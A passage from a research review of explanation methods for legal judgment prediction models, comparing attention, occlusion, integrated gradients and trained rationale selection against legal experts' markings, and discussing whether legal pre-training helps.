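Pawar and colleagues also prompted two small language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, to decide whether a statute applied and to explain the answer in at most two sentences. Each prompt contained a summary of up to 25 sentences from the case and the text of one statute. The language models predicted the statutes less accurately than the attention model, which had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled cases.

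People rated only the language models' explanations. They gave a 2 to explanations that were satisfactory and specific to the case, a 1 to those that were acceptable but had problems, such as merely paraphrasing the statute, and a 0 to those that were wrong or unclear. At least two people rated each explanation in the sample, and the table gives the average scores.

| Cases | Language model | Statute applies | Statute does not apply |
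|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Mistral-7B | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| Indian | GPT-4o mini | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| European | Mistral-7B | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| European | GPT-4o mini | 1.88 | 1.85 |

These are high scores, but all the raters were co-authors of the paper, and the sample included only correct predictions. Two raters gave the same score 83.7% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, partly because nearly all the scores were 2, which made chance agreement high.

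The study can't show which kind of explanation is better, because it tested the two for different properties. It tested the attention model's highlighted sentences for faithfulness by deleting them, and the language models' explanations for plausibility by having them rated. It didn't have the highlighted sentences rated, or check whether the facts in a language model's explanation had influenced its answer.

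A direct comparison would also have to account for the difference between written explanations and highlighted sentences. A written explanation can connect a fact to a legal rule, while readers of a highlighted sentence must make that connection themselves. But a written explanation can also get the facts wrong, whereas a highlighted sentence, even if irrelevant, is taken directly from the case. In one explanation that scored 0, the language model listed a victim's relatives among the attackers.

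### Highlights in the hands of users

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) asked whether attention helps people do legal work, using disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization. To get a domain name transferred, a trademark owner has to establish that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the current holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

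In one study, researchers trained an attention network to predict legal decisions and used its weights to highlight important passages. The network could predict decisions, but in a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of participants' decisions. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, called this attempt "ineffective for decision support".

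That summary slightly overstates the result, because a study of 61 people can miss a modest benefit. If half of them had worked with highlights and half without, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Having each person decide cases both with and without highlights would make smaller effects easier to detect. The result still makes a large benefit unlikely for these users and this task, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

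### Usefulness as a third property

An explanation is useful if it helps people do a particular task better. Faithfulness and plausibility don't guarantee this. Researchers can test this by giving people the same task with and without highlights and comparing how fast and how well they do it.

A highlight can be faithful and plausible but still useless. Suppose a model relies on the sentence that says a domain name contains the whole trademark, and highlights it. An expert would agree that the sentence matters, but anyone deciding the case would already have noticed it. The highlight would save time only if the sentence were hard to find. Highlights can also help users without being faithful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmap, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

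Jacovi and Goldberg warned that plausible highlights can do harm by making a wrong prediction more convincing. This harm may not show up in users' average accuracy, because a gain on cases the model gets right can cancel out a loss on cases it gets wrong. A good user study would report the two kinds of case separately. It would also include people who see the prediction without highlights, since otherwise any benefit might come from the prediction alone.

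Asking people whether an explanation is useful is easier than testing whether it helps them, but it measures only their opinion. In *Vichara*, legal experts rate usefulness separately from qualities such as clarity, which is better than treating a clear explanation as a useful one. But these ratings still don't show whether the explanations help, because people may like highlights that don't help them or benefit from ones they find distracting.

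How useful highlights are also depends on the user and the task. They could help a lawyer who is checking a summary against a long judgment find the passages behind each statement faster. Someone deciding a short dispute still has to read the whole text and weigh it themselves, even with highlights.

Branting considers people who bring a claim without a lawyer. They may want to know why their chance of success is low or what would raise it, and the answer is often something they left out. For example, a complaint might fail because it never states that the domain name contains the trademark. Attention can only weight text that is present, so no heatmap could highlight the missing statement.

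Branting therefore favours two-stage prediction. One set of models predicts from the text whether each of 46 factual features is present, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark, and a second model predicts the outcome from those features. The system could then tell a claimant which feature was missing. This is a good argument for explanations in legal terms, but Branting does not test whether they help claimants more than highlights do, and calls research on what such people need "woefully deficient".

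## Does legal pre-training bring other models closer to experts?

Legal pre-training often improves prediction, but there is little evidence that it generally brings a model's explanations closer to what legal experts mark. Paul and colleagues tested this directly for Indian law. Researchers in Turin later scored other encoders against the same five experts and found that the choice of encoder mattered less than how they prepared the text.

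### Better predictions, within limits

ModernBERT is a newer encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its developers trained it on two trillion tokens, about 500 times as much text as BERT, so it might already have learned enough legal language that further legal pre-training would not help. Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* by continuing the model's pre-training on 8.3 million US court opinions. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

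| Task | Measure | ModernBERT | With US opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort Supreme Court opinions by subject | Micro-F1 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| Choose the holding that fits a citation | F1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Find the passage a court cited | Correct passage in top ten | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Find the passage relevant to a bar exam question | Correct passage in top ten | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Legal pre-training brings small gains, and on the first task they shrink when the model reads more of each opinion. It added 4.7 points when the model read only 512 tokens, compared with 2.2 at full length. For the larger version of ModernBERT, the gain fell from 4.0 points to a statistically insignificant 0.7. Giving the unadapted base model the longer input added 8.5 points.

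The benefit may also be limited to similar text. After training on US opinions, the larger model got better at filling in missing US legal terms but worse at filling in terms from European human rights cases. Stammbach and Henderson did not test outcome prediction, and they suspect their models would do worse on tasks less closely related to US opinions. *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents* (2026) has since adapted ModernBERT to Russian legislation.

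On the Indian appeal task, a larger general encoder can beat a smaller legal one. *Enhancing Legal Document Processing through Natural Language Understanding and Generation techniques* (Benedetto, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 79.2 for RoBERTa-large and 75.8 for LegalBERT when both read only the end of each judgment. Results were mixed in the same group's earlier competition entry, *PoliToHFI at SemEval-2023 Task 6* (Benedetto, Koudounas and colleagues, 2023). RoBERTa-large did best on judgments that decide a single petition, and LegalBERT did best on the larger set that includes judgments on several petitions.

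In a master's thesis from the same university, *Court Judgment Prediction and Explanation based on Transformers* (Curello, 2023), the legal encoders scored higher. With the last 512 tokens of each judgment, LegalBERT scored 75.3, CaseLawBERT 75.5 and a smaller version of RoBERTa 69.6. But RoBERTa improved by four points between three and five passes through the training data, while LegalBERT hardly changed, so longer fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

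### Two legal encoders against the five experts

Curello also compared two legal encoders, CaseLawBERT and LegalLSGBERT, with the experts' markings in ILDC-expert. LegalLSGBERT uses a sparser form of self-attention and can read up to 4,096 tokens. In both models, a recurrent network combined vectors for overlapping chunks of 512 tokens.

For the occlusion explanations, Curello selected the 40% of sentences whose removal most affected the prediction. For the attention explanations, he took the entire chunk with the highest pooling weight. For a general encoder without legal pre-training, he used Malik and colleagues' published occlusion results for XLNet rather than scoring one himself. The agreement scores are averages over the five experts, and higher is better.

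| Encoder | Macro-F1 on appeals | Occlusion, ROUGE-L | Occlusion, Jaccard | Attention, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet (general) | 77.1 | 0.424 | 0.324 | – |
| LegalLSGBERT | 82.1 | 0.466 | 0.325 | 0.436 |
| CaseLawBERT | 81.1 | 0.474 | 0.325 | 0.444 |

LegalLSGBERT, the best predictor, predicted slightly better than CaseLawBERT, but its explanations were slightly less close to the experts', with lower ROUGE-L scores for both methods. Neither difference means much, because the difference in prediction was not statistically significant and the ROUGE-L scores differ by only 0.008.

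The legal encoders matched the experts better than XLNet on ROUGE-L and equally well on Jaccard, but less well on Overlap-Min, where XLNet scored 0.719 against 0.673 for LegalLSGBERT and 0.663 for CaseLawBERT. XLNet also differs from them in more than its pre-training text, so even a consistent lead for the legal encoders would not have shown that legal text was the cause.

The attention scores depended far more on where the chunks began. Curello first cut each judgment from the beginning, which left a short final chunk, and the models usually gave that chunk the highest weight. ROUGE-L was only 0.269 for LegalLSGBERT and 0.322 for CaseLawBERT. He then cut from the end, so the final chunk was always full. CaseLawBERT's explanations grew from an average of 240 tokens to 457, and the scores rose to those in the table.

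With the new division, the final chunk had the highest weight in every judgment in the test set, so always selecting the last 512 tokens would have produced the same explanations without a model. If both encoders gave the final chunk the highest weight every time, the remaining difference of 0.008 must come from their tokenizers, since 512 tokens cover slightly different amounts of text. That difference does not measure whether either encoder identifies what lawyers consider important.

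Curello also found that the texts given to the experts and the models differed slightly. The experts' copies contained extra sentences, usually near the end, which the experts almost always marked. The models' copies had some abbreviations expanded, such as "no." to "number". Correcting these differences raised LegalLSGBERT's ROUGE-L for attention from 0.436 to 0.507, a gain almost nine times the difference between the two encoders. Paul and colleagues' agreement scores may also be affected if they used the uncorrected files.

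### A close match without legal pre-training

The closest match in the Turin work seems to come from a general encoder. In *Boosting court judgment prediction and explanation using legal entities*, Benedetto, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) replaced names, dates and similar details with tags such as "court" or "petitioner" before making predictions. Their models, which appear to use RoBERTa-large, encode each sentence separately and then combine the sentence vectors. Benedetto's thesis gives detailed results.

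Leave-one-out, one of the explanation methods, resembles occlusion but hides one sentence vector at a time. The table shows agreement with the experts on 50 judgments, again with 40% of sentences selected.

| Source of the explanation | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.340 |
| XLNet, occlusion | 0.424 |
| Sentence model, original text, leave-one-out | 0.560 |
| Sentence model, names replaced, leave-one-out | 0.592 |

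Both versions of the sentence model scored well above Curello's legal encoders. This suggests that a model can match the experts fairly closely without legal pre-training. It doesn't mean that general pre-training is better, because the sentence model is also larger and has a different design. Replacing the names improved agreement by a further 0.032, while macro-F1 on the test set barely changed, from 76.9 to 77.1.

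Curello's Overlap-Min scores seem no better than chance. The random-sentence baseline scored 0.687, slightly higher than either of his legal encoders with occlusion, though the samples differ a little.

A close match did not make the explanations faithful. When Benedetto took the original text and removed the sentences that leave-one-out had selected, the model's probability for its prediction rose by 0.059 on average, whereas removing random sentences lowered it by 0.126. This is strange because leave-one-out selects sentences by the effect of removing them. There could be an error in the ranking, or the effects of single sentences may not add up when many are missing.

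The 2023 competition entry's results are not comparable with those in Benedetto's thesis, so they don't show that a legal encoder does much worse. The entry's explanations came from the group's best model for the larger set of judgments, where LegalBERT had been the best encoder. Leave-one-out scored only 0.173 on ROUGE-L and 0.043 on ROUGE-2, whereas random sentences in the thesis scored 0.198 on ROUGE-2. A gap that large suggests that the annotations or scoring differed. None of the Turin studies scores a general and a legal encoder with the same explanation method, model design and data.

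### What legal training changes inside a model

Even if legal pre-training doesn't reliably improve agreement with experts, it could change which words a model relies on. *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024) compares three generative models with identical architectures. Mistral 7B is a general model. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B after further pre-training on 30 billion tokens, mostly legislation and case law from the US, the EU and the UK. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is SaulLM-7B-Base after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses.

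Ho used seven short legal texts, each containing a phrase that other researchers had labelled as a legal concept. In one, they had labelled "notice of retrenchment" as an object of evidence. For each of the 1,024 attention heads, Ho measured the share of self-attention that went to the phrase and how it differed from Mistral's.

For six of the seven concepts, the changes in attention after legal pre-training were skewed towards decreases. Instruction tuning made the skew less negative or more positive for all seven. Ho concludes that legal pre-training often diverted attention from legal concepts. However, large decreases in a few heads can produce a negative skew while the average stays the same. For four of the concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded 0.01. The visualised changes also affected single tokens more than whole concepts. In one head, legal training changed the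 attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the fragments of "retrenchment".

The human labels in this study record what kind of concept a phrase expresses, not how much it matters to a case. The study did not have models predict outcomes or experts mark the reasons for them. Less attention to a labelled phrase is therefore not evidence that a model agrees less with lawyers.

In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) used integrated gradients instead of attention to compare BERT, CaseLawBERT, LegalBERT and a model that Zheng and colleagues had trained entirely on US decisions with its own vocabulary. He tested them on Zheng and colleagues' overruling and holding tasks, and closely reproduced the scores they had reported.

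Belew attributes most of the differences between the models to their tokenizers. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "habeas" into three pieces, and the US model's vocabulary lacks common punctuation marks. But the two models with their own vocabularies were also trained only on legal text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the tokenizer from those of pre-training. BERT and CaseLawBERT share a tokenizer, yet their average total attributions on the holding task were −3.53 and −1.35, respectively. Pre-training therefore seems to have its own effect, though these totals don't show which words gained or lost importance.

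Attorneys had labelled the overruling sentences in this study's dataset, and Belew searched the dataset for phrases that a legal scholar had associated with overruling. But nobody marked which words in an example should count as important, so the study does not measure agreement with experts.

### An experiment that isolates the pre-training text

The evidence supports a general effect of legal pre-training on prediction, mostly for tasks close to the pre-training text, but not on agreement with experts. Paul and colleagues' two pairs of models provide the only direct before-and-after comparison among these studies, and they cover one country, one task and 56 judgments.

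A better test would start every model from the same ModernBERT checkpoint and keep its tokenizer. Researchers would then continue pre-training each model on different text, but with the same amount of text, the same settings and similar document lengths.

| Text for further pre-training | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| None | The starting level of agreement |
| General English | Whether extra training is enough |
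| Indian newspapers | Whether familiarity with Indian names and vocabulary is enough |
| US court opinions | Whether legal text from another country helps |
| Indian judgments | Whether text from the same legal system helps more |

The Indian judgments used for pre-training should exclude every case used for testing. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) excluded its test cases when adapting ModernBERT to about 300,000 Czech decisions.

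Each kind of text would need several pre-training runs, and each resulting encoder would need several fine-tuning runs. Using the same random seeds for every kind of text would give the new layers the same starting values and present the judgments in the same order. At about 20 days per run, as in Paul and colleagues' work, three pre-training runs for each of the four kinds of text would take about 240 days on one graphics processor, or about a month on eight.

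To compare models with experts, each model should encode sentences separately and pool the sentence vectors with attention. The attention weights would then cover the same units that the experts marked, and the shared tokenizer would keep the text identical for every model. Researchers should use the corrected version of ILDC-expert and report agreement alongside macro-F1, with uniform and position-only baselines.

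Repeating the experiment on European human rights cases, and adding European judgments to the pre-training texts compared, would show whether the effect holds across legal systems. If US opinions improved agreement with experts more than general English did on both Indian and European cases, the likely cause would be legal text in general. If pre-training helped only when the text came from the same legal system as the cases, the benefit would be specific to each system.

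A smaller version would require no new pre-training, because Stammbach and Henderson have released their adapted models, which share ModernBERT's architecture and tokenizer. Researchers could fine-tune the original and adapted versions on the Indian appeal task and compare both with the five experts. Any difference could come from the additional training rather than its legal content, but finding no difference would make it unlikely that US legal text has much effect on agreement with Indian experts.

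## Do other explanation methods match experts better than attention?

Occlusion matched Indian legal experts slightly better than attention did in the one study that scored both on the same models, but the experts still agreed with one another much more than with occlusion. Studies of European human rights cases have compared other methods with legal markings but did not test attention, so they can't show whether those methods match better than attention. They do show that a poor match can come from the model rather than the explanation, because models rely on text that a lawyer would ignore.

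### Occlusion on Indian judgments

Malik and colleagues applied a four-step occlusion procedure to a model that encodes 512-token chunks with XLNet and combines them with a recurrent network, without pooling attention.

1. Hide one chunk's vector at a time and run the recurrent network again. The chunk's score is p − p′, where p is the probability of the predicted outcome with the chunk and p′ is the probability without it. If hiding a chunk lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.80 to 0.65, the chunk scores 0.15.
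2. Drop every chunk whose score is not positive.
3. In the remaining chunks, hide one sentence at a time and measure how far XLNet's own score for the outcome falls, divided by the sentence's length.
4. Keep the highest-scoring 40% or so of the sentences in each chunk.

Unlike attention weights, these scores come from an intervention and separate support for the prediction from evidence against it. But they are not fully faithful. Step 3 tests XLNet's own classification layer, which plays no part in the final prediction, so a sentence can rank highly without affecting that prediction. Neighbouring chunks also overlap by 100 tokens, so text near a boundary stays visible in one chunk when the other is hidden.

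Occlusion was chosen partly because other methods had been ruled out. Two methods that trace the output back through the network did not work on this model. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model, was unsuitable for such long documents. Integrated gradients highlighted only scattered words, as attention had.

The table compares the selected sentences with each expert's markings.

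| Expert | Marking | Jaccard | Overlap-Min | Overlap-Max | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad | 0.333 | 0.744 | 0.390 | 0.439 |
| 2 | Sparing | 0.317 | 0.589 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| 3 | Broad | 0.328 | 0.810 | 0.360 | 0.423 |
| 4 | Broad | 0.324 | 0.834 | 0.350 | 0.444 |
| 5 | Sparing | 0.318 | 0.617 | 0.401 | 0.407 |

Pairs of experts had ROUGE-L scores of about 0.61 to 0.87, so the model matched every expert less closely than any two experts matched each other. The Overlap-Min scores, which Malik and colleagues read as high agreement, are on average barely higher than Benedetto's score for random sentences. On ROUGE-L, occlusion clearly scored higher than random sentences.

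Overlap-Min with Expert 4 may be high largely because that expert marked a lot of text. Dividing Overlap-Max by Overlap-Min gives a rough ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer one's, which is 0.42 for Expert 4. The model's extract was probably the shorter text, because BLEU, a translation measure that penalises short texts, was 0.09 for Expert 4 and 0.28 for Expert 2. If Expert 4 marked more than twice as much text as the model selected, many of the model's sentences would have fallen inside those markings by chance.

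Only Curello's comparison of two legal encoders includes attention. Occlusion beat attention by 0.030 on ROUGE-L with both encoders. Attention always chose the final chunk, so occlusion beat copying the last 512 tokens by the same margin. Correcting mismatches between the experts' and the models' texts changed one attention score by more than twice that margin.

### Training a model to choose its paragraphs

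Occlusion explains a model after training. Chalkidis and colleagues instead built a model that selects a rationale as part of predicting which articles an applicant alleges a state has violated. A BERT-type encoder turns each paragraph of the facts into a vector, and two further transformer layers let the paragraphs exchange information. The model then gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1, keeps those above 0.5 as the rationale, and replaces the other paragraphs' vectors with zeros before predicting.

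The scores resemble attention weights but don't have to add up to 1, so several paragraphs can all score highly. The cut-off also means a skipped paragraph contributes nothing, rather than a little through a small weight.

The model never sees experts' markings during training. Extra penalties define what a good selection looks like:

| Constraint | What the penalty discourages | Result |
|---|---|---|
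| Sparsity | Selecting more or less than 30% of the paragraphs | Without it, the model selected about 90% |
| Continuity | Switching between selected and skipped paragraphs | No benefit, so later models omit it |
| Comprehensiveness | Leaving equally useful evidence among the skipped paragraphs | No clear gain over sparsity alone |
| Singularity | A selection no better than a random one | Highest agreement with the expert |

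The sparsity penalty is |0.3 − (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ|, where *N* is the number of paragraphs and zᵢ is 1 for a selected paragraph and 0 for a skipped one. Continuity makes sense for single words, which are hard to read in isolation, but each paragraph of facts can stand alone.

The next table gives mean R-Precision in percent on the 50 cases that have both kinds of rationale, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

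| Method | Silver rationales | Gold rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 30.2 ± 1.1 | 35.1 ± 1.7 |
| Sparsity | 43.1 ± 6.5 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
| Sparsity and comprehensiveness | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 50.9 ± 3.2 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 45.1 ± 2.1 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |
| Direct training on silver rationales | 43.1 ± 5.0 | 51.4 ± 6.7 |

All the trained models clearly beat random selection, but they differ from one another by no more than the variation between runs. Even training directly on the court's references to the facts did not help.

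The best model predicted allegations nearly as well as the legal expert on these cases, with a micro-F1 (F1 over all decisions pooled together) of 87.6% against the expert's 92.3%. Yet the expert had marked only about half of the model's top paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the models treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of torture, and appeals to higher courts as signs of unlawful detention, even without concrete evidence of either. Such mentions may well accompany real allegations, so they could help with prediction without being legal grounds.

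The selections were fairly faithful. On the full test set, the best model's micro-F1 was 72.8% with all paragraphs and 70.5% with only the selected ones. It was still 55.9% with only the skipped ones, so those also contained much of the evidence. The cut-off doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a selected paragraph's vector can contain information from a skipped one, as in Pruthi and colleagues' pronoun experiment.

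### Integrated gradients and misleading cues

With *x* for the real input and *x′* for an empty one, integrated gradients gives each input value the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight path from x′ to x

where *F* is the model's output. Averaging along the path matters when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises with a single input value until the value reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2, the ordinary gradient is 0, which wrongly suggests that the input had no effect. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

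Santosh and colleagues used this method to rank paragraphs in European human rights cases. They scored each paragraph by squaring its token scores, adding them up and dividing the sum by the square root of the paragraph's length. Their model contains pooling attention, but they did not compare its weights with the experts' markings. The table shows R-Precision in percent for the original model and two altered versions.

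| Prediction task | Random | Original model | Paragraph numbers removed | All known cues discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, validation cases | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
| Any violation, test cases | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

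The original model was at most 4.7 points above chance, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. One reason was a flaw in the data for the "any violation" task. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them without examining whether a violation occurred. The facts in these cases usually open with a standard sentence about the applicant's lawyer, so the word "represented" appears in 68% of the "no violation" cases and only 17% of the others. Paragraph numbers also start lower in inadmissible cases.

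The model relied on these accidental patterns. When Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its macro-F1 fell from 81.2% to 51.2%. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could reverse the prediction. A faithful explanation of this model would have to highlight paragraph numbers and the sentence about the lawyer, and legal experts would reject it.

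To find more such cues, they trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words, then asked an expert which of the most predictive words had no legal significance. They also treated the length of the text and the accused state as misleading. Extra networks then tried to guess these cues from the document vector, while training pushed the encoder to make them fail:

encoder's loss = outcome loss − Σₖ λₖ × loss for guessing cue *k*

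The minus sign rewards the encoder when the guesses are wrong, and λₖ sets how much cue *k* counts. Agreement with the experts rose by 3.6 to 5.9 points over the original model. The gain over merely removing paragraph numbers was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons. Macro-F1 hardly changed, going from 81.2% to 81.5% for predicting any violation and from 58.8% to 58.1% for predicting the articles violated.

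The explanation method stayed the same, so the gains must come from changes in the model, which probably relied less on irrelevant text. But the new training also spread the scores over longer stretches of text, which alone might have improved the ranking of paragraphs. In a separate check, an expert rated the highlighting in 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.55 for covering enough text and from 0.48 to 0.63 for avoiding irrelevant words. The expert was a co-author who had also chosen which words to discourage, but saw the highlighted texts in random order.

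### Near-zero correlations

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used LEGAL-BERT to predict, for each article, whether the applicant had claimed a violation successfully, claimed one unsuccessfully, or not claimed one. They compared integrated gradients with contrastive explanations, which aim to show why the model predicted one label rather than another. The contrastive method finds the direction in the model's vectors that separates the two labels, hides one paragraph at a time, and measures how far this moves the vector in that direction.

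The table gives Spearman correlations between the paragraph scores and the silver rationales.

| Actual outcome | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanations | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Violation found | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
| Claim rejected | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

The two methods' Spearman and Kendall's τ correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, and the highest was not statistically significant. Ties in the silver rationales limit the highest possible Spearman coefficient to about 0.8, but the correlations are close to zero even with that limit.

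The low correlations have several possible causes besides irrelevant reasoning. For an article that nobody claimed, there is little reason to expect the model to rely on the paragraphs the court cited. If the integrated gradients scores kept their signs when added up, a paragraph that counted strongly against the prediction would rank last, even if the court had cited it. LEGAL-BERT's limit of 512 tokens could also have excluded many relevant paragraphs, although Longformer, which accepts far more text, did no better. The model also recognised only about 10% of the rejected claims.

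In a separate experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether the model used legal concepts such as the presumption of innocence. They removed from the model's vectors the information that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, then checked whether outcome predictions got worse. They found no significant effect for any of the 27 concepts they tried, and F1 fell by at most 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

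The large apparent fall of 0.26 probably reflects a difference between the two collections of cases that the concepts came from, rather than the effect of removing a concept. The published results give only one starting score for both collections, which is 0.39 for rejected claims. Removing any of the 20 concepts in one collection gave a score between 0.37 and 0.43, while removing any of the seven in the other gave a score between 0.13 and 0.20.

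The finding of no effect is weak evidence too. Judging from the accuracy figures, the test sets probably had about 32 and 22 cases, too few to detect modest changes. For 11 of the 20 concepts in the first collection, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0 even before the removal, so there may have been nothing to remove. The model may not represent these concepts, or it may represent them in a way that a linear classifier can't detect.

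### Attention's mixed record in a 2026 comparison

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested several methods on one model and then showed two of them to a legal expert. They first built a new dataset, because only 1,143 of the 5,263 "no violation" labels in the older European data were correct. The new dataset has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They fine-tuned a hierarchical LEGAL-BERT on 1,573 cases of each kind, and it reached an F1 of 0.77 on the test cases.

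One of the two main methods, MaRC, learns a mask for each case that gives every token a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the token remains visible. It adjusts these values until the visible text preserves the prediction, the hidden text does not, and the visible part is short and mostly continuous. The other method, ISR, ranks passages using several scoring methods, including attention, integrated gradients and LIME. For each case, it keeps the ranking and passage length that change the output most when the selected text is hidden.

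Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness with normalised versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted outcome with the full text, p(R) with only the selected passages *R*, p(x∖R) with those passages removed, and p(0) with all the text hidden. Then

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

NormSuff = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

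NormComp = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

Suff(0) is the same calculation with p(0) in place of p(R). Suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.95 with the full text, 0.60 with only the passages, 0.75 without them and 0.50 with no text. Then Suff(R) is 0.65 and Suff(0) is 0.55, so NormSuff is 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22. Comp(R) is 0.20, so NormComp is 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44. The passages alone recover 22% of the confidence that the full text adds, and removing them loses 44% of it.

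The last two columns of the table show how well the model predicts the real outcome under the same conditions.

| Method | NormSuff, higher is better | NormComp, higher is better | F1 with passages only, higher is better | F1 without passages, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
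| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Attention was no better than random scores on the first two measures, but the passages it selected gave an F1 of 0.73 on their own, the best of any method and close to the full text's 0.77. The invented example above shows how both can be true. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, which worsens NormSuff, but the prediction is still "violation", so F1 doesn't change. F1 also compares predictions with the real outcomes rather than with the model's full-text predictions.

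MaRC's lead on the first two measures is less impressive because its mask is optimised for nearly the same properties. ISR chooses passages by the effect of hiding them, which would explain why it does well on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency. Removing random passages lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, so the model performs badly when text of any kind is missing.

Retraining reduces this problem. Namazov and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from the training and test cases, trained a new model on what was left, and checked how far its performance fell. Attention did best in this test. This suggests that attention finds text that is informative about outcomes. But like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler model, the test doesn't show what the original model used. The attention weights also apply to single tokens, so the results don't directly carry over to the chunk weights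 in Paul and colleagues' model.

### Ten cases before a legal expert

Namazov and colleagues had a lawyer assess the passages selected by ISR and MaRC in ten cases where the court had found a violation, five about a fair trial and five about private and family life. In nine cases, the lawyer judged that ISR's passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one. The lawyer judged the same of MaRC's passages in seven cases. The lawyer did not assess attention alone, so these results don't directly show how well it matches expert judgment.

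With ten cases, the difference between nine and seven failures is meaningless, because a method that fails in seven of ten could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An earlier round of annotation gave similar results, though. Several experts judged individual passages from five other cases, and the majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and eight of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

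The expert mainly complained that the passages were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Another lawyer, who had marked the same cases by hand, usually chose whole paragraphs or long parts of them. MaRC selected 31% more text than the lawyer (5,183 tokens compared with 3,959) but split it into nearly twice as many passages (168 compared with 91).

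Part of the failure may therefore come from where the methods cut the text. A lawyer can learn nothing from a fragment even when it comes from the right sentence. Extending every passage to full sentences would make the assessment fairer, although the expert would also see text that the method had not selected. Cutting the lawyer's own passages into similar fragments would show how much the format matters.

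A lawyer could reject even a readable rationale because the model itself relies on irrelevant text, as Santosh and colleagues' original model did. A more convincing rationale would then only hide the problem. The rejection is therefore a reason to test the model, for example by deleting or inserting the suspicious words.

### Scores from different studies

The scores in these studies can't be put in a single ranking:

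| Method | Compared with | Measure | Chance | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Indian appeals | Sentences from facts and reasoning | ROUGE-L, averaged over experts | 0.340 | 0.424 |
| Trained selection, European allegations | Paragraphs of facts | R-Precision | 35.1% | 53.6% |
| Integrated gradients, European allegations | Paragraphs of facts | R-Precision | 36.7% | 44.8% |
| Contrastive explanations, European outcomes | Paragraphs the court cited | Spearman | About 0 | 0.094 |
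| MaRC, European violations | An expert's verdict | Cases not failing both criteria | Unknown | 3 of 10 |

A ROUGE-L of 0.42 and an R-Precision of 45% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The score expected by chance also depends on how much the experts marked. An R-Precision of 45% would be excellent if they had marked 10% of the paragraphs, but useless if they had marked half, since picking paragraphs at random would score about 50%. The inputs also differ, because the Indian judgments include the court's reasoning while the European texts contain only facts.

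The two studies of European allegations come closest to a fair comparison, because they share the measure and the 50 annotated cases. Trained selection covered 29% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and integrated gradients covered 13%, even after the model was trained against misleading cues. This favours building the selection into the model. But the two models also differ in size and design, and one chose among 40 articles and the other among ten. To isolate the effect of the method, a study would have to apply every method, including attention, to the same model and annotations.

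### Written explanations

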